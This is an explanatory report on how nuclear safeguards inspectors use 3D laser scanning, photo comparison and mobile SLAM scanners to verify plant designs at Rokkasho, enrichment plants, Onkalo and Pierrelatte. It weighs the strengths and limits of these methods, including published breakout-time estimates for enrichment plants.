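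The scanner was less effective in the most tightly packed cells, wherever it stood. The early Mark-I model was also awkward to use. It needed a 16 kg battery, and its laptop had trouble starting up and connecting to the scanner. The JRC and the manufacturer reportedly fixed these faults in the Mark-II.

Merging the scans took much longer than inspectors had expected. When they had not carefully noted the scanner's positions, the scans were very difficult to interpret and fit together. Durst and colleagues say the job took considerable engineering skill, and that inspectors used JNFL's own installation drawings to do it. The merged model was supposed to be a check on those drawings, so using them to build it was a little awkward. A pipe in the wrong place would still show up if the rest of the cell fitted, but fixed targets would have made the model more independent of the drawings.

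Inspectors still had to compare the result with engineering drawings, and Durst and colleagues came to see training in reading those drawings as a prerequisite for using the scanner. The 3DLR made the record of a cell depend less on who made it, but inspectors still needed skill to confirm that the record matched the declaration.

One fault at Rokkasho shows why inspectors needed other kinds of checks as well. Plutonium in the plant is first measured precisely in the input accountability tank, which holds the dissolved fuel. Thin tubes blow air into the liquid, and the air pressure indicates how much liquid there is. The tubes had sheaths to keep them steady. During trials without radioactive material, air collected under the sheaths and made the pressure readings wrong, even though Japanese engineers had already built an exact copy of the tank to study its performance. Ehinger and Johnson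 report that JNFL had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost.

The sheaths were part of the design, so comparing the tank with its drawings would not have revealed the fault. Inspectors had to see how the tank behaved during calibration, when engineers add measured amounts of liquid and record the instrument readings. For the most important vessels, inspectors observed three complete calibration runs. The scanner did not shorten this work, which Ehinger and Johnson describe as slow and cumbersome.

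### Why the scans stayed on site

The scans were almost as detailed as photographs and recorded JNFL's commercial secrets along with design details that were sensitive for safeguards. Ehinger and Johnson say reprocessing designs can be sensitive for commercial reasons and because they could help other countries make weapons material.

Inspectors already kept JNFL's drawings under joint seal in locked cabinets in their office at the plant. The scans had to stay at the plant too. According to Durst and colleagues, JNFL and the Japanese authorities watched to make sure that no inspector took a hard disk of scan data back to Vienna, and inspectors merged, measured and compared all the scans on site.

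This arrangement protected the secrets while letting inspectors use the scanner, but it had drawbacks. A specialist in Vienna could not help with a difficult merge or check a finished model without travelling to Rokkasho. The baseline would also spend decades in a building owned by the company under inspection, so its value depends on the seals and on inspectors checking them. *Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* (Bean, Metcalf and Durst, 2009) lists a related complaint about inspections in general. Inspectors need reference material with them as they walk through a plant, but it is often locked away elsewhere.

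Johnson and Ehinger say inspectors can often verify the most sensitive features indirectly, by watching tests or checking the equipment around them. But Durst and colleagues warned that control of the data could limit use of the 3DLR at other sites. A chipmaker would probably demand similar control, since a scan of its cleanroom would show competitors which tools it uses and how it arranges them. This is an inference from Rokkasho, as nobody appears to have negotiated such a scan.

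### When the cells became radioactive

JNFL started trials with uranium in December 2004, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Uranium trials begin at Rokkasho*. These trials did not involve the intensely radioactive waste in used fuel. World Nuclear News' *Vitrification line tested for Japanese waste* puts the start of tests with used fuel 20 months before November 2007, or about March 2006. After that, inspectors could no longer take the 3DLR into the most radioactive cells.

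Published dates for the scanning differ. Bean and colleagues give 2002 to 2006, while Durst and colleagues, writing in 2009, say it had been in use since 2003. Both could be right if inspectors scanned the cells until the fuel arrived and then kept scanning the areas they could still enter, but that is a guess.

Inspectors knew that the cells would close, so they traced and documented the critical pipe runs. Just before JNFL closed the cells for good, they re-checked a random selection of what was inside. They wanted to maintain continuity of knowledge, which means unbroken assurance that whatever inspectors have verified has stayed the same. Johnson and Ehinger call maintaining this continuity the biggest challenge of the design checks, and they had earlier acknowledged that the effort did not always succeed.

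Finding a change takes two scans, and the IAEA has no practical way to make the second one in a closed cell. The old scan still records what was there, and it would be useful if engineers ever cleaned the cell enough to go back in. Until then, to make sure nobody has added a pipe, the IAEA relies on seals, cameras and inspectors who watch any work inside. If one of those measures failed, inspectors could not scan the cell again to find out what had happened.

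Ehinger and Johnson had concluded from Tokai that, as a general rule, inspectors need a way either to preserve the result of each initial check or to repeat the check throughout the plant's life. They listed a scanner that could go back into contaminated areas as a pending need for Rokkasho, and suggested that future plants include ways to see into important cells from outside.

Engineers have measured radioactive plants remotely for purposes other than safeguards inspections. *Development of Remote Controlled Plant Data Acquisition System (REDAS) for Decommissioning* describes a small Japanese robot with a television camera and a laser range finder. Its developers tested it on a mock-up and planned to use it in a reprocessing test facility before dismantling. GIM International reports that engineers renewing equipment in a reprocessing plant used a camera-based method because the usual laser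 surveying instruments did not suit remote-controlled work. A robot at Rokkasho would need a way into each cell and enough room to move between the vessels. There seems to be no public record of the IAEA re-scanning a closed cell there by any method.

Trouble with turning liquid waste into glass delayed the plant's final tests, and Nuke Info Tokyo's *Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant Problems with the Production of Glass Canisters* predicted that JNFL would have to replace equipment. Replacing equipment in a radioactive area would be a declared change, which inspectors may well need to compare with the baseline.

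The plant is still unfinished, and nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (September 2026) describes its completion as repeatedly postponed. JNFL was once confident of starting in January 2003. At an October 2006 symposium, recorded in IAEA's *Addressing Verification Challenges* (2007), its managing director spoke of full operation in 2007, but by November 2007 the date had moved to February 2008. Japan is running out of space for used fuel, according to Associated Press' *Reactor reboot at world’s largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026). Any scan made before the fuel arrived is now more than 20 years old, although the plant has hardly begun its working life.

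### Three scanners and about 30 trained inspectors

In 2009 the IAEA had three 3DLR units, all older Mark-I models. One stayed permanently at Rokkasho, which left two for the rest of the world. Bean and colleagues estimated that about 40 of roughly 250 inspectors had learned to use the scanner, and that perhaps 30 of them, or 12 per cent of the inspectorate, still worked at the IAEA. Most design checks still relied on hand tools, blueprints and visual observation.

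Durst and colleagues give differing prices for the scanner. They list it at about $120,000 in a summary of its drawbacks, at $150,000 to $200,000 for a Mark-II depending on the size of the order, and at $200,000 in their budget for new units. The lowest figure may be the price of the older model. They recommended that the US government pay for:

- upgrades to the three existing units, at $150,000 in total;
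- three more units, at $600,000, so that each major region could have one and the IAEA would not have to ship scanners from Vienna and risk damaging them;
- a year of training, at $100,000.

The $850,000 total is tiny next to the Rokkasho plant's cost, which Nuclear Engineering International puts at $15 billion, although the money would come from a different budget. Keeping trained people may have been harder than buying scanners, since about a quarter of those trained had left within seven years of the first prototype.

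These numbers are 17 years old, and the IAEA does not appear to have published newer ones. Laser scanning remained in use, however. *3D technologies for Nuclear Safeguards applications* (2018), an abstract for an IAEA symposium, describes it as an established way to verify design information and notes that 3D imaging systems are getting smaller. Smaller scanners would at least address the complaints about weight.

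### How well did it work?

Nearly everyone who wrote about the scanner at Rokkasho praised it. Durst and colleagues call it invaluable and highly effective, and say most inspectors who used it were very impressed. Many people at their workshop were former inspectors or had helped with design checks, so their opinion is good evidence that the scanner was useful in practice.

However, the five main accounts are not independent of one another. Bean, Metcalf and Durst wrote their conference paper about the same workshop, and Ehinger contributed to the workshop report and wrote both Rokkasho reviews with Johnson. Jung and colleagues include members of the JRC team that developed the system. Agreement among these accounts should therefore count for less than agreement among five independent evaluations.

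These accounts also give figures for the instrument's range, scan time, measurement precision and the smallest change it highlights, but not for how often inspectors using it would find an alteration in a real cell. The closest thing to a demonstration is a pair of scans of a glove box, an enclosure in which workers handle nuclear material through built-in gloves. Somebody modified the box between the scans, and the software marked the altered areas in red. This shows the software can find a known change to one accessible object. A cell full of pipes is much harder, because many surfaces are hidden and there are far more places for errors.

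No published account of Rokkasho appears to report a blind test of the scanning, its detection rate, its false alarm rate, or the number of working hours it saved. A blind test would have been fairly simple before the fuel arrived. One team could have moved a valve or added a thin pipe in some cells and left others alone, and inspectors who did not know which cells had changed could have scanned them all. The share of alterations they found would be the detection rate, and the untouched cells would give the false alarm rate.

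No account appears to describe an undeclared change that scanning found at the plant. There may have been none to find, and the IAEA keeps much of what its inspectors learn at individual plants confidential. Inspectors and JRC staff wrote papers on the Rokkasho work in 2004 and 2006, which Jung and colleagues cite. The IAEA issued the 2006 symposium papers on a CD-ROM with the printed proceedings, so fuller results may exist than those in the later reports.

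## How far has laser scanning been used in enrichment plants?

At Rokkasho, inspectors could no longer enter many of the rooms they had scanned because of radiation. They can enter cascade halls throughout an enrichment plant's working life, so it should be easier to scan a hall again and compare the two scans. But there appears to be no public account of anyone doing this. Inspectors check the halls mainly by eye, with photographs as their baseline, and operators have commercial and security reasons to resist a more detailed record.

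### What inspectors look for in a cascade hall

*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) describes the layout of a centrifuge plant then planned at Portsmouth in the United States. Each process building would hold eight groups of six cascades. The centrifuges would stand in rows with pipes, valves, cables and instruments between them, so the floor would be very crowded apart from a central aisle. Pipes from the cascades would cross overhead to headers along a wall, and these would join the headers for the whole building at one corner.

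The cascades normally run in parallel, each taking in natural uranium and producing low enriched uranium. The header pipes determine which cascade feeds which, so an operator could link the cascades in series without moving any centrifuges. Inspectors therefore look for altered header pipes and for undeclared pipes leaving the cascade area.

Added valves and flanges (bolted pipe joints) matter because an operator could connect a cylinder to them and enrich unrecorded uranium without changing the headers. Inspectors therefore also look for cylinders and connecting equipment outside the declared stations. The IAEA's guide to enrichment plants recommends a layout that lets inspectors follow the piping by eye, including every valve and flange that could be used to feed or withdraw gas.

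The 3DLR has a threshold of about a centimetre, so it should be able to find a new header or cylinder in open view. A thin line between two rows of centrifuges would be much harder to find, because the machines would hide it from most scanner positions.

### Two hours' notice and a photo album

The rules for visiting cascade halls come from the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. In the 1980s, the six main holders of enrichment technology outside the Soviet Union and China used the project to work out an inspection approach for centrifuge plants. They wanted inspectors to be able to detect misuse without learning how to build centrifuges.

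In a US contribution to the project, Gordon and colleagues considered 290 combinations of measures, locations and objectives, judged 84 practicable, and ended with ten candidate strategies. In one arrangement they considered, the inspector would have stayed outside while plant staff carried a sealed radiation monitor around the hall. This would have needed a reliable way to confirm the monitor's location from outside, and they doubted that it was practicable.

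Radiation monitors could help show whether high enriched uranium was present. But of the measures that Gordon and colleagues kept, only a visual check of the equipment could confirm that the layout matched the declared design.

The project produced an approach that includes limited-frequency unannounced access. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, explain that inspectors can enter the cascade halls at two hours' notice and compare what they see with photo albums of the verified configuration. According to the IAEA guide, inspectors make unannounced inspections at random several times a year and may also make interim visits, usually monthly.

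The photographs give every inspector the same reference, which is better than memory and sketches. But Durst and colleagues warn that the comparison still depends heavily on the inspector's alertness, because header piping is extremely complex and repetitive. They also point out that nobody checks the quality of these comparisons, so the IAEA would not necessarily know if an inspector had missed a change.

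### Comparing photographs with software

Idaho National Laboratory developed software to make this comparison less dependent on the inspector. The plan was to digitize the old photographs in front of the operator and the national authorities, and to keep the files sealed at the plant. On each visit, the inspector would take a new digital photograph and load it onto a laptop. The software would highlight areas that differed by more than a set tolerance, which inspectors could raise to avoid false alarms from changes in lighting or contrast.

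The laboratory demonstrated the software on a picture of a cascade hall from a brochure by Urenco, a European enrichment company. The software compared the picture with a slightly altered copy. Durst and colleagues report that the software found changes nearly invisible to the naked eye.

This shows that the software can find a small difference between two pictures, but it was a very easy test. The original and the copy had the same viewpoint, lens and lighting, so the only differences were the ones made deliberately. In a real hall, the inspector would have to stand almost exactly where the first photographer stood. If a pipe is 3 m from the camera and the wall behind it is 6 m away, moving the camera 5 cm to one side makes the pipe appear to shift by 5 cm against the wall. The software would have to correct for this throughout the picture, or the inspector would have to raise the tolerance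 and risk missing small alterations.

The test also gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. Durst and colleagues considered the software ready for inspectors to evaluate. They priced a laptop with the software at $30,000 and proposed a $50,000 demonstration covering three nuclear facilities. The demonstration would have been a much better guide to the software's performance, particularly if inspectors had photographed real changes without knowing beforehand where the changes were.

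A laser scan would avoid the viewpoint problem, because software can compare scans from different positions. But the rows of centrifuges in a cascade hall look alike, so automatic alignment could match one row to its neighbour and still appear to fit well. Fixed targets, or distinctive features such as the corners of the building, should prevent this. That is an inference from how alignment works, as there is no published trial.

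### What the public record contains

Jung and colleagues mention use of the 3DLR at one Japanese facility, identified in their references as Rokkasho. They add that tests were under way in large storage areas and for checking reactor containments. They do not mention a cascade hall.

*Combining Measurements with Three-Dimensional Laser Scanning System and Coded Aperture Gamma-Ray Imaging* (2011) is the closest candidate. It reports a combined laser and gamma-ray survey of a working facility that held uranium at several enrichment levels. The published summary does not name the site, which could be an enrichment plant, a fuel factory or a laboratory.

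Later work on lasers for enrichment plants aims to measure how enriched the uranium is. Anheier, Cannon and colleagues (2018), in *Laser-Based Measurement Tools for Future Enrichment Plant Safeguards*, list the 3DLR among the tools the IAEA uses for design verification, but the instrument they are developing for enrichment plants uses one laser to vaporise a little of a uranium sample and three others to measure its isotopes. It could show that a sample was too highly enriched, but it would not record the plant's layout.

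The IAEA has used a new inspection approach at the Georges Besse II plant at Pierrelatte in France since November 2020. *The New Verification Approach Based On Continuous Collection And Analysis* (Vial, Richir and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that continuously collects data from the plant's cylinder scales and mass spectrometers. Inspectors use the data to check the uranium content and isotopic composition of every product and tails cylinder (tails are the depleted uranium left after enrichment). Unannounced visits are still a key part of the approach, because inspectors need to confirm that the data they received while away were genuine.

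The JRC's centre at Ispra developed both the 3DLR and, in cooperation with the IAEA, the analysis software for Georges Besse II. The inspectorates therefore had easy access to people who understood laser scanning. In their summary, Vial and colleagues describe the operating data and the unannounced visits but do not mention scanning. This suggests that scanning was not central to the approach, although inspectors could still have used it during a design check.

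The lack of a record is only weak evidence that nobody has scanned a cascade hall, because the IAEA keeps information confidential and enrichment technology is sensitive. Jung and colleagues cite earlier conference papers on laser systems and on the European Commission's inspection tools, and those papers may contain more. But without a named site, a date and a result, the only guide to how well the 3DLR would work in a cascade hall is its success in other buildings.

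### How quickly could a plant make weapons material?

Even a very good comparison is of limited use if it comes too late. To estimate how much time inspectors would have, analysts measure a plant's capacity in separative work units (SWU). These reflect both the amount of uranium a plant processes and how far it separates the isotopes. The formula is

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

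P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. One tSWU is 1,000 SWU.

Goldston and colleagues define the significant quantity as 26.9 kg of uranium enriched to 94 per cent, which contains almost exactly the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA specifies. Making it takes about 5 tSWU from 8 tonnes of natural uranium, but only 1.2 tSWU from 0.6 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 per cent, so a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already done about three quarters of the separative work.

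Goldston and colleagues considered a plant with a capacity of 4,000 tSWU a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. It has eight units of 500 tSWU a year, and each unit contains ten cascades of 1,000 centrifuges. In their scenario, the operator leaves seven units alone and reconnects the cascades in the eighth, so that nine of them feed the tenth:

| Cascades | Number | Uranium-235 in feed | Uranium-235 in product |
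|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in seven units | 70 | 0.71% | 5.05% |
| Middle group, in the altered unit | 9 | 5.05% | 33.6% |
| Top cascade, in the altered unit | 1 | 33.6% | 94.0% |

Each cascade makes 1 kg of product from every 11.2 kg of feed. The whole plant normally makes about 45 tonnes of 5 per cent uranium a month, so the seven ordinary units make about 39 tonnes. The middle group reduces this to about 3.5 tonnes, and the top cascade to about 0.31 tonnes. That is roughly 12 significant quantities a month, which matches Goldston and colleagues' figure.

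Their higher figure, 17 significant quantities a month, assumes that the operator also has ten days' worth of stored 5 per cent uranium from the seven units. Those units supply only enough feed for about six of the nine middle cascades, so without the stock the altered unit would have spare capacity.

The calculation also assumes that the operator keeps each cascade intact, although cascades designed for low enrichment are the wrong shape for this job and waste some of their capacity. It assumes that the operator sets aside the tails from the upper cascades instead of recycling them, because recycling would require more rebuilding. Goldston and colleagues describe the results as a qualitative guide. The results don't include the time needed to rebuild the pipework and let the gas in the cascades settle into its new state.

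Even so, inspectors would have very little time. At 17 significant quantities a month, the plant would make one in less than two days. Goldston and colleagues think the operator could perhaps rebuild the unit, bring it into balance and make the first significant quantity within days. An annual design check could easily come months too late. A later scan might still find the new pipes, but by then the uranium could have left the plant.

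More frequent visits would be of limited help. In *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) conclude that unannounced inspections can catch the production of high enriched uranium only if making one significant quantity takes about 20 to 30 days, which they expect only at small plants. The Princeton figures suggest such a plant would have to be very small. In another of Goldston and colleagues' scenarios, a plant with a single 500 tSWU unit and a month's stored product could make 1.7 significant quantities in three days of enrichment, once the operator had rebuilt it.

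Both teams therefore favour instruments that work when no inspector is present. At Goldston and colleagues' plant, sensors on the headers would measure enrichment, and load cells would track the weight of the cylinders. But an operator could tell the IAEA that a sudden loss of flow was due to the unit being closed for maintenance. If this happened often, visiting every time would burden inspectors.

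Goldston and colleagues suggest ways to detect the rebuilding itself. Cutting into a pipe would release some uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moist air to form hydrogen fluoride, and commercial laser sensors can detect such gases along paths of more than 100 m. Fixed cameras could watch the headers, with software that reported changes or the presence of workers without sending out pictures. Each instrument would need to send the IAEA only a short status message, perhaps every six hours, indicating whether it was working and whether someone should come and look.

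A permanently installed laser scanner could in principle do the same job as the cameras, although Goldston and colleagues do not propose one. Like the cameras, it would need an extremely low false alarm rate, since each alarm could lead to an urgent inspection. A portable scanner seems more useful after an alarm, when inspectors at the plant need to find out which pipes have changed.

### Changes that use existing valves

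The Princeton scenario involves new connections, but some plants may not need them. Hunt notes in *Integrated Safeguards Concepts for Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plants* that newer cascades can be reconfigured automatically. Operators want this flexibility to efficiently supply customers who need different enrichment levels, but it could also help an operator exceed the declared limit.

A laser scanner records only outer surfaces, but a valve works by moving a part inside its body. If a motor opens a valve between two headers, gas can take a new route while the pipes, flanges and valve body stay where they were. The scans from before and after would be almost identical, and the displacement map would correctly show no change in the pipework, although the plant could now be operating quite differently.

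A scan could show that some manual valves had been turned. If a 15 cm lever makes a quarter turn, its tip moves by about 21 cm, far more than the 3DLR's threshold. But a round handwheel looks much the same after any number of turns. Operators also open and close valves as part of normal work, so an inspector who finds that a lever has moved still has to know which positions are allowed. These points follow from how valves and scanners work, but nobody appears to have published a test of them in a cascade hall.

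An operator with two hours' notice could hardly dismantle a set of new headers, but might be able to reset some valves. Hunt adds that newer designs can quickly and automatically remove the gas from the enrichment equipment, which could get rid of more of the evidence. Inspectors might still find traces. According to the IAEA guide, they have taken environmental samples since 1996 to look for uranium enriched beyond the declared level, although these samples have to go to a laboratory.

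Hunt therefore proposes monitoring enrichment continuously, possibly adding valve monitors, electronic seals and mobile video cameras. Goldston and colleagues focus particularly on sample ports, the small connections through which operators draw gas for analysis, because an operator could use them to link cascades in a new order. They suggest that inspectors identify the combinations of ports that would make this possible and put remotely monitored seals on the critical ones. A scan could help inspectors confirm where the ports are, but the seals would show whether anyone had opened them.

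Designers can make a plant easier to verify before it is built. The IAEA guide warns that a flexible design may help the operator but makes the configuration harder to verify, and it asks designers to consider both effects. Where headers have to cross a closed space, it recommends continuous pipe with no valves and no place to add or remove gas. Access panels can have sensors that alert the IAEA if someone opens them.

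### What inspectors may see and record

The IAEA guide divides activities in a cascade hall into those that inspectors carry out, those that they may watch and those that the operator should conceal. A plant may have fixed inspection routes that show the necessary piping but hide the centrifuge technology. The guide recommends keeping these routes uncluttered, with sampling points within reach and as little portable equipment nearby as possible.

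A fixed route and a tidy hall would suit a laser scanner. Inspectors could return to similar positions each time, and ladders and trolleys would cause fewer nuisance alarms. But any pipe hidden from every permitted position on the route would be missing from the baseline, and the operator would know where these blind spots were.

The guide allows shrouds, such as curtains or covers, only where restricting access can't adequately protect sensitive information. A shroud would hide whatever was behind it from the scanner. It could also cause alarms, because a curtain rarely hangs exactly the same way twice, and a fold that had moved by more than a centimetre would appear on the displacement map. A rigid cover in a fixed position would be easier to compare between scans, but an inspector would still need another way to check the equipment inside it.

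The scan data pose a harder conflict, because the guide says that operators should provide the IAEA with as little commercially sensitive design information as possible. It suggests storing some of this information at the plant under joint seal, as at Rokkasho. The two sides can agree in advance on each view in a photo album, but a scan records the size and spacing of everything within sight, which could include centrifuge details that the inspection route was meant to protect.

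One possible compromise is to adapt Goldston and colleagues' idea for cameras. Inspectors could keep the reference model on a sealed computer at the plant, run the comparison there, and see only the locations of any changes. Both sides would have to trust the software, and the operator would still have to let an inspector look at each location to find out what had changed.

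## How well does repeat scanning work in places that keep changing?

A new pipe in a finished enrichment plant gives an inspector good reason to be suspicious. But where workers are still digging or regularly move containers, most differences between two scans will be legitimate. The closest nuclear examples are Onkalo, a Finnish repository for spent reactor fuel, and the uranium stores at Pierrelatte in France.

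### Scanning tunnels as workers dig them

Posiva, a company owned by two Finnish energy producers, is building the Onkalo repository under the island of Olkiluoto. It plans to seal spent fuel in copper canisters, place them in tunnels in the bedrock and pack the tunnels with clay. *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories*, an IAEA article by Lam Redondo, gives a depth of almost 500 m and an operating life of about 100 years. The Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, has given the repository a favourable safety assessment, but *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment*, published by Nuclear News in August 2026, reported that Posiva was still hoping for its operating licence.

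Okko and Heikkinen (2021), in *Geophysical Methods To Exclude Undeclared Activities At A Geological Repository*, point out that inspectors can verify a repository's tunnels only until workers fill them. After that, nobody can count the canisters again, and Heikkinen (2021), in *Geophysical methods to detect tunnelling at a geological repository site*, warns that if inspectors then lose continuity of knowledge, they can't restore it. Inspectors therefore want to be sure that there are no extra tunnels through which someone could remove fuel. The closed cells at Rokkasho posed the same problem, but at Onkalo workers will keep closing tunnels for decades while digging new ones elsewhere in the repository.

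The design changes too. Posiva can't fix the layout in advance because it may find unexpected rock conditions, according to a 2018 paper by STUK staff in the ESARDA Bulletin, the journal of the European safeguards research association. Posiva has to update its declarations when it makes major changes. A tunnel that differs from an old drawing may therefore be legitimate, so inspectors need to compare each scan with the current declaration.

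Inspectors have used laser scanning at Onkalo since 2014. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) describes how they use two types of scanner. After workers excavate a section of tunnel, inspectors scan it with a high-precision static scanner and add the result to the 3D model. They later re-check the tunnels with a mobile scanner, which measures while its operator moves, and compare the new data with the model.

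This division is sensible because an error in the reference model affects every later comparison, which justifies a slow, precise scan. The re-checks have to be quick because inspectors repeat them, and they can be less precise because an undeclared tunnel would be metres wide. Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues call the mobile re-checks efficient in their summary, but give no detection rate or false alarm rate there. The team comes from the JRC, the IAEA and the European Commission's energy department, so the people judging the method also developed it or use it.

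*Implementing nuclear non-proliferation in Finland* (Okko, 2015) reports that a one-week static scan of the tunnels in 2014 required 65 working days, slightly more than the 60 or so days STUK normally spends on all its safeguards inspections in a year. There was no such campaign in 2016, and the 2017 edition gives this as the reason the IAEA needed only 12 inspection days in Finland in 2016.

Inspectors may eventually need to visit more often. Heikkinen suggests that design checks at a repository could happen every two to four months. This might well be often enough, because tunnelling is slow. Okko and Heikkinen estimate that an intruder who dug towards the repository from a distance would give the authorities several months to react. A short side tunnel from inside the repository would take less time, but even that is very different from an enrichment plant, where an operator might make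 enough uranium for a weapon within days.

### A scanner that inspectors can wear

The JRC developed its mobile scanner, a backpack with a spinning laser sensor above the wearer's head, to reduce this workload. In LIDAR Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Made Portable*, Erik Wolfart of the JRC said that a scan with fixed scanners had taken eight inspectors a week, and that two people with the backpack should need one day. Assuming a five-day working week, that would cut the work from 40 person-days to two. But he made this estimate before the backpack's first inspection, planned for November 2015, and an employee of the company that made the sensor wrote the article.

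The JRC also entered the backpack in an indoor positioning competition against 27 other teams and won with an error of 0.2 m. This is the error in locating the wearer, and locating the wearer is useful for linking an inspector's photographs and readings to places in a plant. The result doesn't show how small a change the system can find.

Euronews' *Nuclear inspection* (2018) shows the backpack at work in Onkalo. Each second, the sensor turned ten times and made more than half a million measurements, with an accuracy of 2 cm. While the wearer walked, the software compared the measurements with a reference model from several years earlier. A tunnel and a door missing from the old model appeared on the screen in red.

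The JRC team already knew about both changes, and a tunnel is among the largest changes anyone could make. The demonstration shows that the comparison works in real time in a real repository, but it gives little idea of how well the backpack would detect small changes. The developers accept that mobile scanners have lower accuracy and resolution than static ones, so the backpack would be a poor choice for finding an 8 mm tube. But an inspector who saw a suspicious area on its screen could go straight to it.

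Inspectors have to update the reference model. If the tunnel was part of Posiva's declared excavation, the red area was a nuisance alarm that would come back on every visit until somebody added the tunnel to the model.

### How drift makes a wall appear to move

A static scanner takes all the measurements in a scan from the same point. A mobile scanner moves as it measures, and GPS doesn't work underground, so the software has to build a map and use that same map to work out where the scanner is. This is called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM).

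Keitaanniemi, Rönnholm and colleagues (2023), in *Drift analysis and sectional post-processing of indoor simultaneous localization and mapping*, describe how a typical system does this:

1. A motion sensor records how the scanner speeds up, slows down and turns, which gives a rough estimate of its path.
2. The software matches surfaces in the newest measurements with the same surfaces in slightly older ones, and corrects the estimate.
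3. It adds the new points to the map.
4. At the end it adjusts the whole path at once, which works best if the operator has returned to the starting point.

Each position estimate depends on the one before, so small errors build up, which is called drift. If the software misjudges the scanner's direction by 0.1 degrees at the start of a straight 100 m tunnel, it will put the far end about 17 cm to one side. Keitaanniemi and colleagues cite an earlier survey of an underground mine in which the drift exceeded a metre over a one-kilometre loop.

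Drift gets worse when the scanner has few distinctive surfaces to match, or when something moves during the scan. Even someone opening a door can cause it. A smooth tunnel is difficult because one stretch looks much like the next, so the software can measure the distance to the walls but not how far the scanner has travelled along the tunnel. Rough rock should be easier because its bumps are all different.

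Keitaanniemi and colleagues measured the drift of a handheld scanner in a Finnish university building with about 950 square metres of hallways, stairs and rooms. They first made a reference from 63 static scans, using 24 spheres as registration targets. This took three and a half hours, and the mean error was 3 mm. One of the researchers then walked the same area with the handheld scanner in ten minutes. The drift was mostly vertical and reached its maximum of 10.6 cm in the middle of the route.

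The drift moved whole rooms without changing their shape much, so individual rooms still looked right. An operator can miss this kind of error until they compare the map with something else. If an inspector had compared this scan with the static one at a threshold of 2 cm, the software would have marked whole floors as changed although nothing had moved. Keitaanniemi and colleagues warn that drift can cause such false alarms.

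An experienced inspector might be able to tell drift from a real change, because drift shifts everything in an area by a similar amount, while a moved door shifts relative to the wall around it. But a real change could be hard to spot among hundreds of square metres of false ones.

The researchers reduced the drift from 10.6 cm to 0.2 cm by cutting the walk into sections and fitting each one to between six and ten small patches of the static scan, such as parts of walls and furniture. They got the best results with sections of about 30 seconds and software that could bend the point cloud as well as turn and shift it.

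This correction is risky for inspectors because it assumes that the patches haven't moved since the reference scan. If a patch is on a partition that somebody has moved by 5 cm, the software will bend the new scan to shift the partition back towards its old place, and the change may disappear from the map. Patches on bare rock or structural columns would be much safer than patches on furniture. This is an inference from how the correction works, since Keitaanniemi and colleagues were documenting a building and not looking for concealed changes.

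The JRC's backpack limited drift in a different way. Its project leader, Vitor Sequeira, told Euronews in 2018 that the system worked with a reference model, and that the team wanted future versions to locate themselves without one. If the software matches every new measurement to the same fixed model, an error in one position doesn't carry over to the next. Where the model doesn't cover the surroundings, such as in a tunnel nobody has added yet, the software would presumably have to rely on its own map, and drift could begin again. Extending the model after each excavation would remove nuisance alarms and also help the backpack find its position on the next visit.

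### Finding the changed parts of a uranium store

At Pierrelatte, the French company AREVA kept natural, depleted and reprocessed uranium in a very large number of containers. Inspectors often seal a store so that they don't have to recheck everything inside. According to *The Application of 3D Laser Scanning Techniques for the Efficient Safeguarding* (2010), workers at Pierrelatte moved containers too often for this, and the containers' design and the way workers stacked and handled them ruled out individual seals.

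Inspectors therefore had to check large numbers of containers in person during the annual inspection, and sometimes in between, which exposed them and the plant's staff to radiation. The material was not considered highly strategic, so inspecting it was an obvious place to look for savings.

The JRC tested laser scanning there, in halls and outdoors, with help from AREVA and the French authorities. Inspectors compared a new scan with one from the last verification to find which parts of the store had changed. They could then roughly check the operator's declared movements against those changes and focus their physical checks on the areas where something had moved.

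Suppose a store has 2,000 containers and somebody has secretly removed ten. If inspectors check 100 of the listed positions at random, they have only about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. A scan of every position would reveal all ten gaps unless other containers hid some of them, which is likely in a stack several rows deep.

The JRC's paper reports that the technique was very effective in making the checks more efficient and contributed to a significant reduction in radiation dose. Its summary doesn't give the doses, the number of containers or the hours saved, so the size of the benefit is unclear. A dose reduction is plausible, since inspectors who know where to look can spend less time among the containers. However, the scan was only a first check, because it could show where a container was but not what was in it.

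A robot could reduce the dose further and repeat the scan more often. *Autonomous Robot Navigation with Rich Information Mapping in Nuclear Storage Environments* (2019) describes one that maps the position and orientation of each uranium hexafluoride cylinder. In tests, it found cylinders and updated an existing map after the storage area had changed, although errors in its estimates of their positions limited the map's accuracy. A map of individual cylinders is easier to compare with an operator's inventory than a map showing which surfaces have moved.

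Engineers have tried similar systems outside the nuclear industry. *Evaluation of a Smart Mobile Robotic System for Industrial Plant Inspection* (2024) reports a test at a chemical plant in Marl, where software compared a robot's scans with a reference model and picked out clusters of points that had changed. *AutoInspect* (2024) describes a system that locates itself in an earlier map and looks for objects that have changed between missions. It has been used on a walking robot, among others. The earlier map can come from a static scanner, as at Onkalo, but the developers usually have the system make its own.

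### Updating the baseline without losing the old one

Both nuclear sites used scans to show inspectors where to look, and both had to update their reference to include legitimate changes. At Onkalo, inspectors extend the model as workers dig. At Pierrelatte, they looked for changes since the last verification, which suggests that each verified scan became the reference for the next.

The same approach is useful for methods that detect features inside the rock. Okko and Heikkinen considered radar, seismic surveys and other ways to find a hidden tunnel behind a wall. Because natural features of the rock would cause many false alarms, they concluded that the best way to avoid them was to make a baseline survey, repeat it later and examine only the differences.

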